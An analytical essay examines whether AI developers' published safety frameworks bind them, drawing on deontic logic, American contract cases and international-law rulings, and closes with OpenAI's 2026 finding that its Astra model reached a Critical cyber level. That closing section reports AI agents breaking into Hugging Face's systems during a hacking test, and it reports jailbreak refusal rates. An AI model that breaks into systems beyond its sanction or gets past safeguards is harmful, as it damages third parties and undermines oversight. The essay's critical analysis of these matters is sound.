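This reply leaves it unclear who could release the developer. A lender can forgive a debt, but nobody speaks for "the public", and a promise to everyone may not be a promise to anyone. Still, the developer is not released just because nobody can release it. Daniel Kading, one of Singer's early critics, imagined that A promises B to do something after B's death. Once B has died, B can no longer release A, but A still has the obligation.

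The developer also cannot assume that people would agree to release it. Schofield points out, in a passage Schaab quotes, that knowing a neighbour would let someone in does not entitle that person to enter without asking. In a similar case from Muñoz, a driver has promised a lift from the airport to a friend who would happily find another way home. Muñoz thinks the promise gives the driver no reason to make the trip, but the driver still has to phone first.

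The amendment power limits what the public can claim. A developer that has said from the start that it may revise its framework has arguably promised only to follow whichever version is in force. That is a much weaker promise than one to secure the weights under all circumstances. But the promise to follow the current version is still unconditional, and a developer does not revise that version by failing to meet it.

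### Duties that begin with a failure

A fallback duty specifies what a developer should do after breaking an unconditional duty. Philosophers call such duties contrary-to-duty obligations. *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example "If you have hurt her feelings, you should make amends." People need such duties because they sometimes neglect their main ones, and what they do then matters.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that these duties are surprisingly hard to state without contradiction. His puzzle has four sentences, given here with the symbols used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, where *g* means that Jones goes and *t* that he tells his neighbours he is coming:

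1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. O(*g*)
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them so. O(*g* → *t*)
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them that he is coming. ¬*g* → O(¬*t*)
4. He doesn't go. ¬*g*

All four sentences could easily be true together. But if Jones ought to go, and it ought to be that he tells them if he goes, then he ought to tell them, which is O(*t*). And since he does not go, sentence 3 implies that he ought not to tell them, which is O(¬*t*). Standard deontic logic, the usual formal logic of obligation, does not allow both to be true.

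Giving both conditionals the same form avoids the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If sentence 3 is written as O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), it follows from sentence 1 alone. If sentence 2 is written as *g* → O(*t*), it follows from sentence 4 alone. Neither should follow, since Jones's duty to help does not determine what he should tell people if he stays at home. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes how many systems of this kind make the sentences either inconsistent or dependent on one another.

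Suppose the developer takes Jones's place. It ought to secure the weights, and it ought to be that, if it secures them, it tells its customers that they are secure. If it doesn't secure them, it ought not to tell customers that they are. It doesn't secure them. The developer should therefore not claim that the weights are secure, and it would do better to admit the problem. The logical trouble arises because the developer still has its first duty, to secure the weights.

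If Jones's failure to go cancelled his duty to go, sentence 1 would become false as soon as sentence 4 was true. It would then be impossible to derive that he ought to tell the neighbours, and the puzzle would disappear. But Jones would also have done nothing wrong by staying at home, so he would have nothing to make up for. A fallback duty therefore makes most sense if the main duty survives the failure. Requiring a developer to pause, or repair its safeguards, when they prove inadequate does not release it from the duty to have adequate safeguards.

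According to *On Chisholm's paradox*, the usual lesson of the puzzle is that what people ought to do depends on the best world they can "get to" from this one, not on a perfect world. A developer could misuse this by arguing that, since its weights are insecure and a perfect world is out of reach, it should now do the best it can by releasing the model with a warning. But the best it can still do may well be to secure the weights in June and release nothing before then.

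The wording of a commitment matters because a fallback duty can look much like a choice. Let *r* mean that the developer reports the failure. A developer under O(*s*) and ¬*s* → O(*r*) must secure the weights and, if it fails, must report the failure. Reporting fulfills the second duty, but the developer has still broken the first. A developer under O(*s* ∨ *r*) must either secure the weights or report that it hasn't, so it keeps its promise fully by reporting. Anthropic's promise either to keep to the safeguards in its Risk Reports or to report noteworthy departures takes this second form. If a company's central safety standard took the same form, the company could fulfill its commitment just by reporting that it hadn't met the standard.

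### "We cannot meet it, so we need not try"

Another defence appeals to the principle that ought implies can, meaning that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. On this view, a developer that cannot secure its weights against criminal gangs has no duty to do so. The principle is plausible, since it seems unfair to blame a company for failing at something no company could do, but it helps developers less often than it might seem.

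The principle that no one has a duty to do the impossible does not apply to most bans. A promise not to release a model until its weights are secure requires the developer to refrain from releasing it, which the developer can do even if it can never secure the weights. The principle can only remove a duty to achieve a result, such as an unconditional duty to secure the weights by 1 March.

Even if a developer cannot meet its own standard, it doesn't follow that it need not try. A developer usually finds out what it can do by trying, and an attempt that falls short may still keep out most thieves. A duty to try would be pointless if the developer knew in advance that every attempt would be useless, but few companies will know that about their own security.

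A developer may also say "cannot" when it is unwilling. If it says it cannot secure the weights by March, it may mean that it cannot do so while also launching the model in February, or without moving engineers off a profitable product. It could choose to make those sacrifices. Avoiding a very large sacrifice may be a good reason to break a promise, but a developer that gives this reason is claiming that something outweighed its duty, not that it had no duty. Schaab allows that other considerations can outweigh a duty, and still treats duties as demands that people need an excuse for violating. So the developer should have to say what it would have had to give up and why that mattered more. Inability and unwillingness are hard to separate in some cases, such as a company that could meet the standard only by going bankrupt, and I know of no sharp line between them.

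Sometimes a developer cannot meet the standard, but only because of something it did. Suppose it dismissed half of its security staff in January and therefore cannot secure the model weights by March. Or suppose it trained a much more capable model than it had planned, which attracts thieves that its security was not designed to stop. If inability excused the developer in these cases, anyone could escape a duty by making themselves unable to perform it.

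Hobbes excuses someone for not knowing the law if he lost the means of knowing it through an accident "not proceeding from his own default". Hobbes was writing about ignorance, but the restriction seems just as sensible for inability. One can also accept that ought implies can and still hold the developer responsible. In January the developer could still have kept its promise, and it broke its duty by making that impossible. Perhaps in March it no longer has a duty to do what it now can't do, but it is in breach either way, and any fallback duty applies. Courts also have rules against profiting from one's own failure.

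### When the developer can see the failure coming

A developer may also predict that it won't meet its standard even though it could. Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, discuss a case of this kind, asking whether Professor Procrastinate should accept an invitation to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, and he is able to do both. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone else will write a decent review.

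Jackson and Pargetter say he should decline. They are actualists, who evaluate an option by what the person would actually do after choosing it. Possibilists say he should accept because he could then write the review, and they think treating his laziness as a fixed fact excuses him too easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the issue as whether facts about how someone would freely act help determine that person's obligations.

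Jackson and Pargetter accept an odd consequence of actualism. In a passage reproduced in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they say that Procrastinate ought to say no, and also that he ought to say yes and then write, though he cannot do both. They explain that he ought to say no only because he would not write if he said yes. If he did say yes and write, that would no longer be true, so he would not have been obliged to say no. He can therefore do everything he ought to do, which matters to them because they think no ethical theory should make that impossible.

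For the developer, training the dangerous model corresponds to accepting the invitation, and securing it corresponds to writing the review. An actualist who expects the developer to neglect security will say it ought not to train the model, while a possibilist will say it ought to train the model and secure it. Neither will say it may train the model and leave it unsecured, since that is the worst available outcome. So even under actualism, which gives predictable failure the most weight, the prediction is a reason not to train the model and does not excuse failing to secure it afterwards.

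Even a small chance that a developer will fail to secure a model can make it better not to train it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secured model is worth 10, no model is worth 0, and an unsecured model is worth −100. If a developer is 90 percent sure it would secure the model, training has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, which is worse than not training. It would have to be about 91 percent sure to break even. *Probabilism*, a more recent paper in the dispute, bases its solution on the idea that the future is open. That seems closer to a company's real position, since a company can estimate whether its future management will keep a promise but can hardly know.

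Declining may do little good if a rival will train the same model anyway, and that would change the ranking of the outcomes. But this argument depends on what the rival does, and the developer's own expected failure does not strengthen it.

Once the model exists, the choice is harder. An actualist might say that if a developer would break a promise to secure the weights by June, it should not make the promise, and should instead delete the weights or pay a more reliable company to store them. Possibilists will complain that the developer's bad habits have reduced its obligations. The complaint has some merit, but the developer has some control over those habits. If it can set aside the money in advance, or give someone else the power to stop a release, it can change what it would do, and then the two sides no longer disagree about this case.

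### Who judges the judgement

Suppose the developer promises to secure the weights "in our honest judgement". Someone may ask whether that judgement was honest, then whether the developer's answer was honest, and so on without end. The same company makes every judgement in the series, so none of them is a check on the one before.

Hobbes saw the danger in letting people interpret the rules that apply to them. A crafty interpreter, he wrote, could make a law mean something its maker never intended, and then "the interpreter becomes the legislator". He therefore held that only the sovereign may appoint interpreters. This doesn't help with a developer, which is already both legislator and interpreter of its own commitments. At Anthropic, for example, the officer responsible for the policy also makes the judgement calls about what it means.

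The regress leaves the duty without content if the weights count as secure simply because the developer calls them secure. The developer could then breach the duty only if it said it had. But a judgement can be final and still be wrong, as when a referee awards a goal although the ball never crossed the line. Hobbes accepts this about judges, whose decisions settle cases, and writes that "No man's error becomes his own law". On this reading, the ordinary meaning of "secure against criminal gangs" and the facts about gangs and their methods determine what the developer has to do.

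Even if the promise depends only on what the developer honestly believes, that belief is a fact the developer can be wrong or dishonest about. Internal messages might show that its engineers had warned of an open door for months and that no executive believed the official assessment. The duty would then still require something of the developer, even if no outsider ever saw the messages. The regress makes a breach hard to discover, which is a serious defect in a public promise, but it doesn't show that there was nothing to breach. There would be nothing to breach only if a clause let the developer decide conclusively whether it had been honest.

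An outside auditor has less to gain from a particular answer than the developer does, although the regress remains in principle, since someone could ask who checks the auditor. Which answer needs checking depends on the promise. Under the flat duty, a developer gains by declaring its weights secure, and an admission of failure is believable because it goes against the developer's interest. Under the conditional duty or the duty with an exit, the developer avoids inspections by declaring that it has failed, so an outsider would need to check that declaration.

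## How courts treat promises whose maker judges performance

People often promise to do something only if they are satisfied that a condition holds. For example, a buyer may promise to pay for a portrait if he likes it, or a company may promise to sell land if its board approves. American judges usually hold that such promises are binding, provided that the buyer or board judges honestly. A safety framework is usually not a contract, so these rulings don't settle what a court would order an AI developer to do. But they show how judges with no stake in the outcome have handled such promises.

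### Promises that commit the speaker to nothing

An illusory promise sounds like a commitment but leaves the speaker free to do as he likes. Open Casebook's *Illusory Promises* gives the example of someone who offers to sell his car "if I feel like it", which commits him to nothing. Offering to sell it on condition that he mows the lawn tomorrow probably doesn't commit him either, since he decides whether to mow. Offering to sell it on condition that it rains tomorrow does commit him, because he can't control the rain.

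The usual test comes from section 77 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a non-statutory summary of American contract law that judges often follow. Open Casebook's *Formation* reproduces the section, which covers people who make a promise but keep a choice between several ways of performing it. Their promise counts as something given in exchange only if each option would have counted by itself, or if one would have and there is a substantial possibility that events will remove the others before they choose.

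Suppose a bank pays a developer to promise that it will either secure its model weights or report that it hasn't. That promise passes the test because the bank might have paid for the report alone. If the alternative to securing the weights were carrying on as before, the promise would fail, because nobody would pay for that. So a commitment that lets a developer report a failure instead of meeting its standard is weak, but the developer has still promised something.

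Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead is also fairly strong. The promise depends on what Anthropic believes about its rivals, but Anthropic can't choose how fast they work, so the condition is largely outside its control, like the rain. This assumes that Anthropic is honest about its belief. If it could end the duty just by announcing that it no longer believed it had such a lead, the condition would be as much within its control as mowing the lawn.

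### Honest judgement

The Supreme Court of California dealt with this problem in *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), in an opinion by Justice Spence. Peter Mattei was planning a shopping centre next to Amelia Hopper's land. She offered to sell him the land for $57,500, and he accepted the same day. He paid a $1,000 deposit and had 120 days to complete the purchase, on condition that an estate agent obtained leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". He wanted tenants for the shopping centre before he had to buy the land.

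Before the 120 days were up, Hopper's lawyer said she would not sell on those terms. Mattei obtained satisfactory leases and offered the rest of the money, then sued when Hopper didn't hand over the deed. The trial court sided with Hopper and called the agreement illusory. On this view, Mattei had promised nothing because he could have walked away at any time by saying he disliked the leases, so Hopper wasn't bound either.

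The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Spence held that Mattei's duty to judge the leases in good faith was enough to make his promise a real one. Mattei could not have escaped the contract just by saying he was dissatisfied. Spence quoted the first Restatement, from 1932, which distinguishes dissatisfaction with what a person has received from dissatisfaction with the contract itself. A person may refuse to perform only if he is genuinely dissatisfied with what he has received.

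Two lower courts had suggested that clauses like Mattei's were illusory because they gave a judge no objective standard to apply. Spence rejected this reasoning, since good faith is itself a standard.

The same distinction applies to a developer that promises not to release a model until it judges the model safe. If executives approve the safeguards because a launch date is close, they have not judged whether the safeguards are adequate. Under Spence's rule, reserving that judgment to itself would not protect the developer.

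However, Mattei could have escaped his duty by claiming to be dissatisfied, whereas the AI developer escapes by claiming to be satisfied. A court can test whether either claim is honest, but people can honestly believe what suits them, and this makes an honest judgement less reassuring from the developer than it was from Mattei. Mattei had good reason to judge the leases strictly because he would have to live with them for years. The developer is judging its own safeguards, and others bear most of the harm if it is too generous.

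### When the judgement must also be reasonable

Courts sometimes require more than honest dissatisfaction. Spence divided satisfaction clauses into two groups. If a clause concerns commercial quality or whether a machine works, a court asks whether a reasonable person would have been satisfied, but if it concerns taste or personal judgement, the court asks only whether the dissatisfaction was genuine. He put Mattei's leases in the second group because a landlord has to weigh many factors together, such as rents, renewal terms, and each tenant's finances and character.

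Judge Posner (1983), in *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc.*, had to decide which of the two tests applied to a factory's walls. General Motors had hired Baystone to extend a Chevrolet plant in Muncie, Indiana, and Baystone had hired Morin to put up aluminium walls. The contract made the owner's decision on "artistic effect" final and left the acceptability of the work "strictly with the Owner". The finish of Morin's walls looked uneven in bright sunlight from an acute angle. General Motors' representative rejected the walls, Baystone replaced them, and Morin sued Baystone for the $23,000 it was still owed.

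The jury, instructed to ask whether a reasonable owner would have been satisfied, found for Morin. Posner's court, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, upheld the verdict. Under section 228 of the Restatement, judges prefer the reasonableness test whenever it is practicable. Posner compared two extreme cases. If a steel plant rejected a shipment of pig iron because it wasn't pretty, a court would ask whether that was reasonable. If someone commissioned a portrait and reserved the right to reject it, a court would ask only whether he honestly disliked it. An unpainted factory wall seemed closer to the pig iron, and there was evidence that the replacement walls had the same stripes.

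Posner saw the reasonableness test as an estimate of what both sides would have agreed to if they had foreseen the dispute, not as protection for weaker parties against bad bargains. Morin would have charged more to accept the risk of a fussy inspector, and General Motors would probably not have paid extra for the right to be fussy about a factory. But he added that General Motors could have rejected the walls unreasonably if the parties had really intended it to have that right.

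A safety framework contains both kinds of judgement. Other engineers can test whether a filter blocks known attacks, so a court could ask whether a developer was reasonable to rely on it. Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable seems more like judging the leases. Bengio and colleagues found no clear method for defining an acceptable level of risk, and without one a judge would probably ask only whether the developer was honest. A better science of risk might let courts apply the stricter test of reasonableness to later frameworks.

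Whoever judges performance must properly examine the work as well as be honest about it. Open Casebook's *Breach* reproduces examples from the Restatement in which an owner agrees to pay $20,000 for repairs once an architect is satisfied with them. If the architect inspects the work and is honestly dissatisfied, the owner owes nothing, even if other experts disagree. But if the architect never inspects it properly, or makes a gross mistake about the facts, the court asks whether he should reasonably have been satisfied.

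By the same reasoning, a developer that declares a model below a danger threshold without running the tests has not exercised the judgement it promised. This may be the most useful part of the analogy, because an outsider can check whether the developer ran the tests much more easily than whether it was sincere. However, the rule exists partly to protect builders from losing their pay, and no member of the public is in the builder's position.

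Under the Restatement, when contract wording has two reasonable meanings, courts also generally prefer the one that is worse for whoever drafted it. Anthropic's lead clause is unclear about exactly when a delay ends. If the clause were in a contract, a court would tend to read it as keeping the delay in force.

### A promise that its maker can rewrite

Honesty and reasonableness matter less if the promisor can change the text. Judge Prado considered such a case for the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, in *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness, USA, Incorporated* (2012). The gym chain's employee handbook sent all employment disputes to private arbitration, but it also let the company "revise, delete, and add to" the handbook. John Carey, a former sales representative, sued over unpaid overtime, and the company tried to force him into arbitration.

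Prado's court refused to enforce the promise to arbitrate because it was illusory under Texas law. If an employee asked for arbitration and the company preferred to go to court, the company could have changed the handbook for that dispute. Prado called this an "escape hatch". The company had to notify employees of changes, but that did not solve the problem because an employee could know about a change and still be harmed by it.

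An earlier Texas case, about the oil services company Halliburton, went the other way. Halliburton could also amend its arbitration programme, but its amendments did not apply to disputes it already knew about. It could end the programme only on ten days' notice, and ending it did not affect disputes that had already arisen. Halliburton's promise was therefore binding, even though Halliburton could change it for the future.

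Under this approach, a power to amend makes a promise empty only if the promisor can use it to escape a duty that has already fallen due. Anthropic's policy has no clause like Halliburton's to protect a delay that has already begun from later amendments. A Texas arbitration agreement with a similar gap would be unenforceable.

How far this reasoning extends is uncertain. In the Fifth Circuit's *Kimberly Ramirez v. 24 Hour Fitness USA, Inc.*, a gym member relied on *Carey* to challenge her membership agreement, and the judges treated the *Carey* rule as "arbitration-specific". Prado himself noted that notice may be enough under Louisiana law.

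A larger problem is that people usually call a promise illusory to escape their own side of a bargain. 24 Hour Fitness lost because it was trying to hold an employee to a bargain that did not bind the company, and Hopper argued that the buyer's promise was illusory to try to avoid selling her land. People who cite a safety commitment usually want the developer to keep it, but if a court called the commitment illusory, the developer would be free of it.

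### Causing one's own failure

Contract lawyers distinguish a condition from a duty, much as logicians distinguish a conditional duty from an unconditional one. In a Restatement example, a merchant promises to pay for shipping on condition that the ship sails directly to Portsmouth, but the ship stops at another port on the way. The merchant owes nothing, but the shipowner has not broken the contract, because he never promised to sail directly. If he had also promised to sail directly, he would lose his payment and be in breach.

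Someone who controls the condition on which his own duty depends may still breach the contract if he does nothing to meet that condition. Suppose someone agrees to buy a house on condition that a bank approves his mortgage, then changes his mind and does nothing to get the approval. Under the Restatement, he has no duty to make the bank approve, but a court will read into the contract a duty to make reasonable efforts to get it.

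Section 245 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts states what lawyers call the prevention doctrine. If a party breaches a duty, and the breach contributes materially to the failure of a condition on which another of its duties depends, a court excuses the condition and the party must perform as though it had been met.

In *Jacobs v. Tenneco West, Inc.* (1986), Justice Best applied the section to a company whose duty depended on a decision by its own board. In 1973 Tenneco West agreed to sell farmland, subject to its board's approval. Its officers never put the sale to the board, and the company later argued that the board would have rejected it. In an earlier appeal, the court had held that the company had an implied duty to ask the board, and that the board had to confer. Best held that, because Tenneco had broken this duty, it had to prove that the board would have rejected the sale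 in good faith. A jury had found that the board would have approved it, and the buyers got the land.

The trial judge had found no evidence of bad faith by the officers, and Tenneco relied heavily on this. Best replied that section 245 does not distinguish between malicious and merely negligent breaches.

Suppose a developer signs a contract with a large customer, promising to let an outside auditor inspect its security every year once its monitoring system catches 95 percent of simulated attacks. In January the developer moves eight of the system's ten engineers to a new product, and in December the system catches 70 percent. The developer declares the goal unmet and says it therefore owes no inspection.

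A court would probably imply a duty to make reasonable efforts, and moving most of the team might well breach that duty. The developer would then have to show that the system would have missed the 95 percent mark even with all ten engineers. If it couldn't, it would have to let the auditor in. The customer would not need to prove that anyone wanted the system to fail.

The prevention doctrine thus closes much of the loophole in conditional duties. It adds little to an unconditional promise or a ban on release, because failing the standard doesn't free the developer from either.

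The doctrine has limits. A developer has to make only reasonable efforts, not the greatest possible ones, and a judge would find it hard to say whether six engineers would have been enough. According to the New Jersey Courts' *Charge 4.10F*, a set of model jury instructions, a condition still counts if it would have failed whatever the defendant did. A developer might well be able to prove that about a safeguard at the edge of current science. Under the New York Courts' *Thor Props., LLC v Chetrit Group LLC*, the doctrine applies only where it is consistent with what the parties intended. If the contract had said that the developer could move staff as its business required, the customer would have accepted the risk.

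A breach also requires a duty. Anthropic says that the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap are not hard commitments, so even if they were in a contract, it would be difficult to argue that underfunding one of them was a breach. Readers of a Risk Report can still ask whether the goal would have failed anyway, which is the question Tenneco had to answer.

### Why a published policy is rarely a contract

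The argument so far has assumed a contract. American courts generally enforce a promise only if it was part of an exchange. Under the Restatement's definition, reproduced in Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts*, the promisor must seek something, called consideration, in return for his promise, and the other person must give it in return for that promise.

A promise can be binding even if what the promisor gets in return is worth little to them. In 1869 William Story promised his nephew $5,000 if he would give up drinking, smoking, swearing and gambling at cards or billiards until he was 21. The nephew did, and New York's highest court later held that the promise was binding because he had given up, at his uncle's request, things he had a legal right to do. The court rejected the argument by the executor of Story's estate that the nephew had only benefited from abstaining.

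Even a definite promise is much weaker when nobody gives anything in return for it. Open Casebook's *Enforceability* includes an English case from the 1870s in which John Dodds offered to sell a property to George Dickinson and promised in writing to keep the offer open until 9 a.m. on Friday. On Thursday he sold it to someone else. The judges held that Dodds was free to do so because Dickinson had given him nothing in return for keeping the offer open.

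A published safety framework resembles Dodds's promise because the developer tells the world what it will do before releasing a dangerous model and asks nothing of its readers in return. Verkerke quotes the legal scholar Stanley Henderson, who explained that promises without an exchange are the least worthy of enforcement because people may make them carelessly and they are less likely to be economically useful. The concern about carelessness applies less well to a document that a board has approved after months of drafting, but courts don't make a general exception for promises made carefully without an exchange.

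A customer, employee or investor could still bargain for a contract clause that requires the developer to follow its framework, much as Morin's contract incorporated a list of General Motors' standard conditions. They could then sue under their own agreement, but everyone else would still have only the published text. Statutes and consumer-deception law can apply to a published policy without any bargain, but they are separate from contract law.

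The developer can also avoid being bound by writing in advance that its commitment has no legal effect. *Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017) reproduces section 21 of the Restatement, under which a promise can form a contract even if its maker didn't intend it to be legally binding, but showing an intention that it have no legal effect may prevent a contract from forming.

### What someone who relied on the policy would have to show

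American courts sometimes enforce a promise made without an exchange because someone relied on it. Under Section 90 of the Restatement, the promisor should reasonably have expected the promise to lead someone to act or hold back from acting, the promise must have had that effect, and enforcing it must be the only way to avoid injustice.

Most members of the public would fail the second requirement because they have never done anything differently because of a safety framework. An engineer might have a stronger case if a recruiter showed her the developer's promise to pause if its safeguards fell short, and she turned down a higher salary elsewhere as a result. She would have lost money by acting on the promise, and the developer could have expected this, since it was using the framework to recruit her.

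The engineer would still have to show that the developer had made a promise. Section 2 of the Restatement defines a promise as words or conduct that "justify a promisee in understanding that a commitment has been made". A sentence such as "we will delay" might qualify, but a list of goals that the developer says are not commitments almost certainly wouldn't. If the developer reserved the right to amend the policy, her reliance is also harder to defend, because she could have read that the policy might change.

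Vague wording does not necessarily defeat a claim by someone who relied on a promise. Metzger and Phillips describe cases in which courts protected such people, and they note that the Restatement expressly approves of this, although such cases were controversial and relatively rare.

Even if the engineer won, the remedy might do little to serve the framework's purpose. Under section 90, a court may limit the remedy as justice requires. It could compensate her for the salary she gave up, but it would be much less likely to order the developer to stop training a model, since a stoppage would cost far more than she had lost.

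### Public promises by states

International law does not generally require a promise to be part of an exchange, so it offers a closer parallel to a company's promise to the whole world. The main authority is the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Nuclear Tests* (1974). Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not take part. But during 1974 France's president and ministers said in a communiqué, at press conferences and before the United Nations that the tests planned for that summer would be the last in the atmosphere.

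The Court held that these statements bound France. A state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to be bound, and no other state has to accept the declaration, reply to it or give anything in return. The judges based this on good faith, because other states are entitled to trust such declarations. They also refused to read an arbitrary power to reconsider into France's statements. They then voted nine to six to dismiss the claims as having lost their object, because France had already promised what the two countries wanted.

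France's promise covered only what France had said. When France announced a new series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case. The Court refused because its 1974 judgment had dealt with tests in the atmosphere. This is consistent with the Court's statement in 1974 that statements limiting a state's freedom should be read restrictively.

The argument about confidence applies to AI companies too, but only as a moral argument, because the legal rule concerns states. A developer that makes a solemn public promise so that people will trust it cannot fairly excuse itself later by saying that nobody gave anything in return. Nor can it fairly claim that it may take the promise back at will because it made the promise alone.

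Most safety frameworks also differ from France's declaration in ways that favour the developer. Developers usually reserve the power to change their minds, whereas France had not, and the Court declined to read that power into its declaration. Other countries could also detect for themselves whether France had stopped testing, and its promise did not depend on whether it judged the tests unsafe.

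The Court has also been cautious about finding such promises. In *Frontier Dispute* (1986), a case between Burkina Faso and Mali, Mali's president had told a journalist that his country would accept a mediation commission's decision on the border even if the line ran through the Malian capital. The judges found no binding promise, partly because the two countries could easily have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted to be bound. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that publishes a policy when it could have signed a contract with a government.

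### Obligations that only the promisor can judge

Hersch Lauterpacht, a British judge at the same Court, wrote the best-known attack on self-judged duties in a separate opinion in *Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957). French investors held Norwegian bonds, and France argued that Norway had to repay them at their value in gold. France had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1949, except for matters within its national jurisdiction "as understood by the Government of the French Republic". Acceptance was reciprocal, so Norway invoked the French exception against France, and the Court dismissed the case.

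The majority applied the exception as it stood because neither country had challenged its validity. Lauterpacht agreed that the Court could not hear the case, but for a more radical reason. He argued that if France could decide for itself whether it had any obligation to appear before the Court, it had accepted no obligation at all, and its acceptance was only "a declaration of a political principle and purpose".

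Lauterpacht accepted that states must act in good faith, but he thought the wording left the Court no power to check whether France had done so. Spence, by contrast, treated Mattei's promise as real because a California judge could examine whether Mattei was honest about the leases.

His argument applies with some force to a framework in which the developer has the final say on whether a duty exists and nobody else may question its honesty. Such a framework could fairly be called "a political principle and purpose." But most frameworks also contain duties that don't depend on the developer's opinion. For example, Anthropic has to publish its Risk Reports on time, and anyone can see whether it has.

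Lauterpacht also concluded that the French exception invalidated France's entire acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, because France would not have accepted jurisdiction without the exception. A self-judged clause probably would not invalidate a whole safety framework, because a company could keep its promise to publish reports even if its promise to pause were worthless.

His opinion has less weight than a judgment, and it concerned the powers of a court. The International Court of Justice's statute lets it decide disputes about its own jurisdiction, and the French wording took that decision away from it. A developer that judges its own safety usually doesn't take that power from a court, because no court was responsible for judging it.

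### "Which it considers necessary"

A World Trade Organization panel took an intermediate position in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine complained that Russia was restricting the passage of Ukrainian goods through Russia to Central Asia. Russia relied on a security exception in the main treaty on trade in goods. The exception lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in listed circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations".

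Russia argued that these words left the whole matter to its own judgement, so the panel could not review it. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that a panel could not review a state's use of the exception. The panel disagreed. It found that "which it considers" did not apply to the listed circumstances, so it could decide for itself, as a question of fact, whether there was an emergency.

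The panel gave Russia more discretion on the remaining points, but with limits. A state can generally decide what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith and cannot relabel a trade dispute as a security matter. It must also explain those interests, and the explanation must be more detailed the further the situation is from armed conflict. The measures must be plausibly connected to the interests. If they are, the state decides whether the measures are necessary.

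Russia won on all of these points. The panel found that Russia's relations with Ukraine had amounted to an emergency since 2014 and that the transit restrictions were not an implausible response.

The panel's method is useful for reading a safety framework because it separates the conditions that the promisor judges from those it does not. Anthropic's lead clause leaves some conditions to the company's opinion, but the duty starts when there is "clear evidence" about competitors, and the clause does not add "in our view" to that phrase. Under the panel's method, an outside reviewer could examine that evidence independently and then ask whether Anthropic's stated beliefs were honest and plausible. Anthropic would reply that its own staff have the power to interpret the policy, which no WTO member has over the trade treaty.

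A plausibility test is also lenient. A developer would fail it by claiming to have lost its lead when no competitor was close, but would pass by choosing the most convenient of several defensible estimates, which seems the more likely problem.

Ukraine could bring its complaint because both countries had agreed in advance to let a panel hear such disputes. People who doubt a developer's judgement usually have no agreed reviewer to turn to, and even where one exists, its ruling may not change what the developer does. In December 2022 other WTO panels rejected American attempts to justify steel and aluminium tariffs under the same exception, and the United States said it would keep them.

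## What companies decided when they judged themselves

Outsiders can rarely test whether an AI developer has judged its own safety honestly, but developers have now made several such judgements in public. In 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether a model had reached the highest risk level in its framework, and Anthropic whether AI was speeding up its research enough to cross a threshold in its policy. Both companies eventually concluded that they had reached these thresholds. How soon they did so depended partly on whether they acted while still uncertain or waited for proof.

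### OpenAI and the Critical level

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the Critical level needs sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI restates the cybersecurity threshold for that level in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model meets the threshold if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

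On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the unreleased model that became GPT-6 Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and test results a few days old.

OpenAI also halted some work that summer, though not only because of the threshold. In July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, to improve isolation and monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it gave both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for urgency. It held back some larger training runs for future versions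 of Astra beyond those two weeks, and restarted a big one on 28 August.

By 1 September the evidence was much stronger. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws. In assessments led by experts, it also built two other attacks. One escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and the other gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

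OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It could have avoided this by reading its definition narrowly, since one browser and one operating system are arguably not "many" critical systems. The finding also led to new safeguards. OpenAI warned customers that these might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

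### Whether the release met the framework's terms

OpenAI still released Astra. Its framework allows release at the Critical level, but only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards met this standard, and AFP reported that the rollout began two days later. OpenAI planned to limit access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then expand it to more defenders.

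If OpenAI honestly held that belief, the release complied with the framework as written. It is harder to say whether the belief was correct. For a model this capable, OpenAI had required itself to robustly prevent malicious users from mounting serious attacks with the model, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took without being asked.

To assess protection against malicious users, OpenAI tested Astra on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further safeguards to stop the remaining requests, about one in twelve, such as separate classifiers that detect misuse and closer monitoring of risky accounts. The refusal rate alone is not enough to judge whether the protection was robust.

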